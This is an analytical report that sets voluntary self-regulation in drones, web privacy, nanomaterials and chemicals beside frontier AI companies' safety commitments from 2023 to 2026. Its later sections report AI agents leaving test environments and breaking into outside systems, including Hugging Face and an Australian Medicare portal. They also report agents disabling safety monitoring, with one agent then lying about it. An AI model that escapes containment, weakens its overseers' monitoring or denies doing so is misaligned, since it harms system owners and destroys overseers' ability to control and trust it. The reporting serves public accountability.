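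Congress ordered the FAA in 2024 to propose such a rule within four months and finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal, known as Part 108, came out almost a year late, on 7 August 2025. The White House has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The hardest question is which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The owner of an old light aircraft would have to buy a transmitter or watch for drones that are hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the agency's plans to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

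The FAA missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for the final rule, as Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the rule is in force, a company that wants to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight must ask the FAA for individual permission, as every commercial operator had to before 2016.

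## Voluntary programmes meant to hold off rules: online privacy, nanomaterials and chemicals

DJI introduced its no-fly zones on its own and was free to drop them. In three other industries, companies or officials set up formal voluntary programmes while governments were considering binding rules, and someone later measured the results. American websites promised to respect their visitors' privacy. The British and American governments asked makers of nanomaterials to report what they were producing. Chemical companies pledged to run safer and cleaner plants.

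### Websites and the threat of a privacy law

In the late 1990s the United States had no general law on what a commercial website could do with the names, addresses and shopping habits it collected. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could bring a case against a site that broke its own privacy policy, but it could not make a site adopt one. A site therefore faced less risk of an FTC case if it made no privacy promises.

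The FTC encouraged companies to regulate themselves and judged them by four principles that government agencies had developed since 1973. Notice means telling visitors what information a site collects and how it uses it. Choice means letting them refuse uses of their data beyond completing the purchase. Access means letting them see and correct their data, and security means taking reasonable steps to protect it.

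In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed more than 1,400 websites. In the sample that represented all American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about their practices, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one four months later, according to FTC testimony. The FTC gave the industry more time to protect everyone else, and gave it more time again in 1999 after Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, found that many more sites had posted privacy statements. In early 2000 FTC staff examined 335 randomly chosen busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

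| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest sites with any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Random sample with any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Random sample addressing all four principles | n/a | 10% | 20% |

The random samples make progress look faster than it was. The 14% came from Federal Trade Commission data on 674 commercial sites of every size, while the later samples covered only sites with heavy traffic. Comparing only the busiest sites is fairer, and they also improved every year.

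Most of the improvement was shallow. The FTC counted a single line offering to stop email updates as a privacy statement. A site earned credit for notice if its privacy policy said anything at all about what it collected, how it used the information and whether it passed it on. Even so, only 55% of the 324 randomly chosen sites that collected personal information earned that credit. About 20% of them addressed all four principles at least in part, compared with 42% of the busiest sites. FTC staff read the sites' promises but did not test whether the sites kept them.

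The industry's main method of enforcement was the privacy seal, a badge that a site could display if it accepted a seal company's rules and some monitoring. Only 8% of sites in the random sample had one, compared with 45% of the busiest sites.

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, a report asking Congress for a law that would apply all four principles to consumer websites. Its main argument was that the leading companies' standards were not spreading to the rest. Orson Swindle, who dissented, complained in an attached statement that by the majority's logic "no numbers can ever be high enough". He had a point about access, since an advisory committee of 40 experts had just failed to agree on what reasonable access meant, and it was hard to blame websites for not providing it. But only 41% of the sites met the basic standards for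 notice and choice, which were much easier to define.

Another commissioner, Thomas Leary, dissented in part. In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he argued that merely mentioning privacy could mislead visitors into thinking a site protected them well. He favoured a law on disclosure. If he was right, the rise from 14% to 88% could have left some visitors worse informed.

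### The FTC changes its mind

Timothy Muris became the FTC's chairman in June 2001. In a speech on 4 October he said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (2001) announced that it would spend 50% more on protecting privacy under existing laws, including by holding companies to their published promises.

Muris argued that a privacy law would impose costs on an internet economy that was already slowing, and that a law for websites alone would ignore shops and catalogues that collected the same information, according to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001). He also pointed to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 financial privacy law under which banks had just sent notices to their customers. "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," he said, according to Chief Marketer's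 *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda*. That experience was a good reason not to rely on notices, but it had less bearing on whether visitors should be able to see their data or refuse to have it sold.

Privacy groups and some of Muris's fellow commissioners replied that refusing to ask for a law would penalise the companies that already protected privacy, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. If they were right, some of those companies would have benefited from a law.

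The best evidence that self-regulation was still working came from the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank that favoured light regulation. It repeated the FTC's survey in December 2001, and *Web Survey Finds Decline in Collection of Private Information* (International Information Programs, 2002) reprinted its summary. Among the busiest sites, the share that let outsiders such as advertisers track visitors with cookies had fallen from 78% to 48%, and the share that gave visitors a choice about the sale or sharing of their information had risen from 77% to 93%. Only 12% of the random sample displayed a seal, up from 8%.

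These results came two months after Muris's speech, so they reflect how sites behaved while a law still seemed possible or had just become unlikely. The collapse of internet companies may also explain part of the fall in tracking, since many advertising firms had gone out of business.

### What became of the industry's programmes

Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, traced the privacy programmes of this period for the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group.

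| Programme | Began | Early membership | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group (firms that sell information about people) | 1997 | 14 companies | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | No substantive activity reported after 2001 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
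| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 companies | Two members by 2002, revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | June 2000 | Large companies such as IBM and Ford | Handed over its work in 2002 |

The Privacy Leadership Initiative started the month after the FTC asked for a law and lasted about two years. The Individual Reference Services Group announced that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had made its own rules unnecessary, but the act did not cover the group's members, and Congress had passed it almost two years earlier. Gellman and Dixon cite reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened by regulation and did not want to keep paying for the group.

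The end of the internet boom could also explain the decline, particularly that of the Network Advertising Initiative, since several advertising networks failed or merged. It is a poor explanation for the Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included some of the largest companies in the country. The Network Advertising Initiative also revived, issuing new principles and gaining members, when the FTC became interested in online advertising again in 2008. The threat of rules explains both the decline and the recovery, as the cost test in the first section would predict.

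Gellman and Dixon left out TRUSTe, the largest seal company, because it had changed so much over the years. It had licensed more than 1,200 sites by 2000 and was still in business in 2011, so their list makes the industry's record look somewhat worse than it was. But TRUSTe's seal was not a reliable guide to which sites to trust. They quote a 2006 analysis by the researcher Ben Edelman, who found that 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites on the list he used. A seal that is easy to get may attract dubious sites, because they have more to gain from it than sites that visitors already trust.

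BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureaus, was stricter. Companies had to post a policy, accept independent verification and take part in a scheme for settling complaints. Gellman and Dixon suspect that these requirements kept many companies away. None of the programmes in the table was both strict and popular for long.

Government involvement did not solve the problem. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. Three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many companies claiming to comply did not. The department responded to reports of non-compliance mainly by warning that it could not guarantee its list of certified companies was accurate. The European Union's highest court struck down the arrangement in 2015.

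California made one part of self-regulation law. From July 2004 it required commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. Most busy sites already did, so the law required little more of them.

### Asking nanomaterial makers to come forward

A nanomaterial has particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. At that size a familiar substance can behave in new ways that make it useful but may also make it harmful. In the United States, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a chemical new to the market. The EPA treated a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same substance, so a company could sell nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, without a new review.

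Governments set up the voluntary programmes for nanomaterials and presented them as preparation for possible rules. The British environment department, Defra (2009), said it had too little evidence to judge the risks or know whether existing controls covered them. From September 2006 it asked companies and researchers to send in what they knew about the physical properties and toxicity of their materials. It planned to run the scheme for two years, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

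Defra had received 37 replies when it consulted on the scheme, but far fewer organisations sent data. A year after the launch it had nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). Official advisers recommended clearer guidance to increase participation. The total was still nine the following May, when Defra began paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The number of submissions eventually rose to 11.

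The EPA launched its own programme in January 2008 after more than two years of meetings and consultations. In the basic part, companies would have six months to report existing information about each material, including its hazards, its uses and how they protected workers. In the other part, they would pay for new safety tests. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly.

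By 8 December 2008, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had agreed to help with new tests, all of them on carbon nanotubes or similar carbon particles. Most submissions described the material and its uses, but very few included studies of whether it was toxic or what happened to it in the environment.

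### How much was missing

The EPA did not have a list of all the nanomaterials on sale, so it built one from a public catalogue of suppliers' materials and a public inventory of consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanotechnology. It counted a chemical as commercial if the catalogue listed at least five forms of it or the inventory listed it in at least one product.

On this basis the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The unreported share was smaller when counted by chemical, because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. Companies had reported on 28 of 91 existing chemicals that were probably in commercial use at the nanoscale, leaving about two-thirds unreported. For 13 of those 28, they had described only materials for research, and excluding these raises the unreported share to 84%.

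The list was rough. It included foreign suppliers, on the assumption that Americans could import their products, and some items that the law behind the programme did not cover. It missed products whose makers did not advertise their use of nanotechnology. But even if half of the listed materials did not belong on it, about 80% of the rest would still have been unreported.

Companies had little reason to take part. Reporting a material could make a rule more likely by showing the regulator that the material needed one. The EPA also used its programme to identify several companies that should already have filed legally required notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials. Companies that did not take part avoided that attention and faced no penalty.

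The EPA nevertheless called its programme successful so far, because it had learned things it would not otherwise have learned within a year. That assessment is reasonable if the alternative was to do nothing, but not if the aim was to establish which materials were safe. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) was more critical. The EPA itself concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

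In 2006, 22 companies answered the Australian chemicals regulator's first voluntary request for information on nanomaterials. Only seven answered the second, in 2008, according to Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010).

Mandatory rules came slowly. From 2013, France required annual declarations from anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year, and it received more than 3,000 in the first year. That total isn't directly comparable with Britain's 11 submissions, because France's threshold was low and a company could file several declarations, but these factors don't explain so large a difference. The EPA said in January 2009 that it would consider compulsory reporting, but it didn't publish a rule until January 2017. The rule required companies to report existing information once and did not require new tests.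 From 2020, the European Union required companies registering chemicals to provide specific information about their nanoscale forms.

The poor response therefore did American companies very little harm for eight years. Unlike the firms in Maxwell and colleagues' model, most of them gave up nothing, and the law was still slow to come.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

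Unlike a privacy seal, Responsible Care was compulsory for the association's members, which included most of the largest chemical companies. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and talking to people living near their plants. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not at first require an outside audit or set explicit penalties for failing to follow the codes.

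Researchers could measure the results because Congress had responded to Bhopal with a disclosure law. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes these reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers companies both inside and outside the association. No comparable source existed for website privacy or nanomaterials.

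Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the inventory to follow more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity, then compared every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. If a typical paint plant with 200 workers released 10,000 weighted pounds, one of the same size that released 15,000 would count as dirtier than expected. They combined the plants' scores for each company and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

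Pollution fell at both member and non-member companies, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members were improving more slowly. A member could truthfully advertise that its emissions had fallen since it joined, although non-members were doing at least as well.

### Did the worst polluters join?

King and Lenox also found that companies with higher emissions for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme. A programme that attracts poor performers will look ineffective if researchers only compare members with non-members.

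Suppose a member cuts its emissions from 150 tons to 120 while a similar non-member cuts its own from 100 to 75. The member still emits more, but that could be because it started higher. The size of the cut is a better test, and the member cut 20% while the non-member cut 25%. King and Lenox therefore looked at improvement over time. Their comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for changes that coincided with joining. For example, a company might have joined because it planned to expand its dirtiest plants.

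In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from companies' private reasons for joining. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They first predicted whether each company would join from facts about other companies, such as how much those companies polluted and their links to the trade association. These facts may make membership more attractive, but they should not directly affect the company's own pollution. The economists then estimated the effect of membership using only the part of the decision to join that these facts could predict.

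Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel about three and a half years of decline.

The 15.9% is uncertain for two reasons. The method could mislead if other companies' pollution affected a plant directly, for instance by leading a state to inspect every plant in that branch more often. The inventory also relies on companies' own estimates. If members reported more honestly, perhaps because they had promised to be open with their neighbours, they would look dirtier relative to other companies than they were. Still, two teams using different methods found no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution in its first decade.

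The programme may have done better on accidents. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Members had good reason to prevent accidents for their own sake, because an explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news. Ordinary emissions mostly harm people downwind, who may not notice them.

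From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to get certified by independent auditors. The studies' data end in 2001 or earlier, so they can't show whether certification worked. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim procedures it doesn't have. But auditors certify a company's management system, not its emissions, so a plant could pass while polluting more than its competitors.

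### When firms follow through

Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds, reports and fixes its own violations can receive a lower penalty. Some companies that report violations also commit to policing their own compliance in future. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to see which of them kept that commitment.

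Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so when they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

The result for closely watched plants fits the privacy programmes, which weakened when the FTC's attention moved elsewhere. The result for threatened plants is harder to apply, because the websites faced a possible law for the whole industry, not penalties for past violations. Still, it suggests that a threat may do more to make companies sign a promise than to make them keep it, and inspection afterwards seems to matter more for keeping it.

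Short and Toffel could not assign inspections or threats at random, so the plants that volunteered without being threatened may have behaved better because they were already the most conscientious, not because they were spared a threat. Regulators also had a binding law to enforce at these plants and the power to inspect them closely, whereas the FTC had no general power to inspect websites' privacy practices in this way.

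The finding about poor compliers also helps to explain Responsible Care's record on pollution. The programme attracted companies that polluted more than their peers, but for more than a decade it relied on them to assess themselves.

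## What frontier AI companies promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies, like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, have mostly judged for themselves whether they were keeping their promises. Most of those promises are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires a company to make. The table shows four of the collective commitments that leading developers have joined since July 2023.

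| Promise | Companies | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | None | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | An auditor or evaluator that each company engages | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several took part, with no formal signatories | None | None |

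Companies also made their own promises. The best known was Anthropic's promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

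In two commitments on safety, companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. In two on security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining four covered marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, studying harms to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

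In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could therefore release model after model without red-teaming and still meet its commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September text closed most of this loophole by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

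Companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) repeated this clause for the companies that signed in September. The administration presented the commitments as a first step, and in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order that October, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Nobody cancelled the commitments, so they nominally remain in effect.

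The commitments announced in July included no way to check whether the companies kept them. O'Brien and Miller reported that some called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues tried to provide the missing check by breaking the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

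They then scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements in total. For evidence, they collected blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and similar documents, and used an AI search tool to find others. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, news stories and outside analysis did not count.

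Wang and colleagues report an average score of about 52% in their published abstract. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

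Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and not say how, since describing a defence can help an attacker. Some of the zeros belong to companies that largely do not develop models, for which the promise made little sense. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how easy it would be to steal a model, but it does show that the public had almost no way to find out a year and a half after the first companies signed.

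The method can also score a company too highly. OpenAI, the top scorer, promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. This promise was separate from the White House commitments, but a study of companies' own publications would miss this kind of failure.

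The study also has no baseline. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are large companies, most of which published research on the safety of their models before 2023, so they might have scored well without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify what would count as keeping a commitment, and that they publish a report six months after making it, partly to show what they changed because of it.

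### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and most of the large American developers. Four more companies joined later.

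Each company promised to publish its own frontier safety framework, setting out which dangerous capabilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. It also promised to name thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

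The governments created no body to monitor the promises and set no penalty for breaking them. But the deadline was clear, and anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept a list of the frameworks and had counted twelve by December 2025.

| Company | First published a framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
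| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Naver, Magic | Mid-2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 as a draft, August 2025 in full |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 |

Of the twelve companies on METR's list of published safety policies, three had already published theirs when they promised to do so at Seoul. Six published in the month of the deadline, much as crypto exchanges removed Tether's coin only when a regulator set a date. Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments were missing from the list, including Mistral, IBM and Zhipu.

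xAI, Elon Musk's company, came closest to meeting the deadline in form only. Its February document was marked as a draft and applied to future models that it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date in May, and published the final version in August.

Google struggled with a related promise, to report publicly on its models. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental and said it had already done the safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching the Seoul commitments. The lapse was short, but calling a release experimental can let a company delay safety reporting on a product that millions of people can use.

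*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, although the main commitment they had signed was to name thresholds for intolerable risk.

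The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, asks outside experts to grade companies on a wider range of conduct. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute takes a side in the debate, and many of its graders' judgements rest on companies' own publications. Its ranking still broadly agrees with that of Stelling and colleagues, who used a different method and also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top.

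Several of the frameworks also had escape clauses. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception considerably weakens the Seoul promise, because companies face the most pressure to neglect safety when a competitor is already doing so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models then on the market were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

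Anthropic would test a model in training each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Each capability level required its own safeguards. If a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models until they were.

In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, Anthropic's commitment always allowed the company to loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. The board could also amend the policy, provided the company published the changes.

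For over two years the policy affected what Anthropic did. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached level 3 for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model's weights. The filters used computing power and sometimes refused harmless questions, and adopting them was over-compliance because no law required them.

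But the policy also became easier to satisfy. The October 2024 version lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against some of the most sophisticated insiders. The company published both changes. The second is harder to defend because it relaxed the standard just before the standard was first due to apply.

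Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development. It listed what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved most of the stricter safeguards for future models to the second list. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing some of the reports. TIME, which broke the story, reported that the company would consider delaying development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

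### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model was clearly safe, but they did not show that it was clearly dangerous either. A single company probably could not provide some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as protecting model weights against the best-resourced governments. Governments had not acted, although the company had hoped in 2023 that policies like its own would lead to rules for everyone. The company also argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

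This is the problem of the five firms in the first section, where each does better by leaving restraint to the others.

Critics answered that Anthropic had known all this in 2023. They argued that a promise to stop is worth something only if it holds while competitors keep going, and that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise because it attracted employees and made customers and officials trust the company more. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME he worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

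The critics are right that Anthropic broke its word in the ordinary sense. It told the public that it would do something costly under certain conditions, then withdrew the promise when those conditions looked likely to arise. In a narrower sense it did not break its word, because the policy allowed amendments and Anthropic is not known to have trained a model past a threshold while the old rule was in force. That distinction is little help to anyone who relied on the promise, since a company that can amend a rule before it applies is never bound by it. DJI was equally free to drop its geofence, though it had never promised to keep it.

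Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who was pressing the company to drop limits on military use of its models. The timing raised another suspicion, that this pressure had prompted the policy change. It is weak evidence, because those limits were not part of the scaling policy and a change this extensive must have taken months to write.

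Anthropic's new policy is more candid than its old one, which committed the company to safeguards that it doubted it could build. Readers of the old policy could not tell which promises to believe. Regular risk reports also give outsiders something to check at fixed intervals, whereas they cannot check a promise to pause until a crisis comes. But the commitment to report requires Anthropic only to write the reports.

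Anthropic still measures its models against thresholds. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, it had already treated the lower threshold, for known kinds of weapon, as reached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had given much the same ambiguity as a reason for rewriting the policy.

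### A six-week delay

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that its purpose was to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted it.

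Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a similar wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, from every leading developer. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long, which is a fair measure of how much competition limits what one company will do alone.

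The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and other companies are not waiting.

The estimate supports Anthropic's argument in February that one company can do little by stopping alone. It is less useful for judging the delay itself, whose stated purpose was to secure the next model before training it. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the rest of the industry is not delayed. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did unless Anthropic discloses what it fixed.

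### How companies disclosed their agents' misconduct

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, began to break into other people's computers. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them.

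The most damaging case was a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to cut it off from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A month later, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that staff had warned about security months before the breach. OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

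OpenAI has published more cases of its agents misbehaving than anyone else. By 16 October it had described 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), so readers learned of many of them only after several months. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

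Such an admission is unusual, and a company that cared only about its image would not have made it. The totals don't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than Anthropic's. The companies may count different things, their agents do different amounts of work, and the more honest company will look worse, as honest chemical plants might have in the Toxics Release Inventory. Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases they left out.

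A company can also publish a case without having told the victim promptly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A delay of about three months matters even when the harm is small, because only the system's owner could have checked what the agent had touched and fixed the vulnerability.

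The 2023 commitments did not clearly cover models that break in by themselves. Companies had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, but they wrote those promises more with dangerous users in mind. Lawsuits have begun to fill part of the gap. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

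### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

These incidents led to a new promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a short text that the White House published under two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the earlier promises in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign this one.

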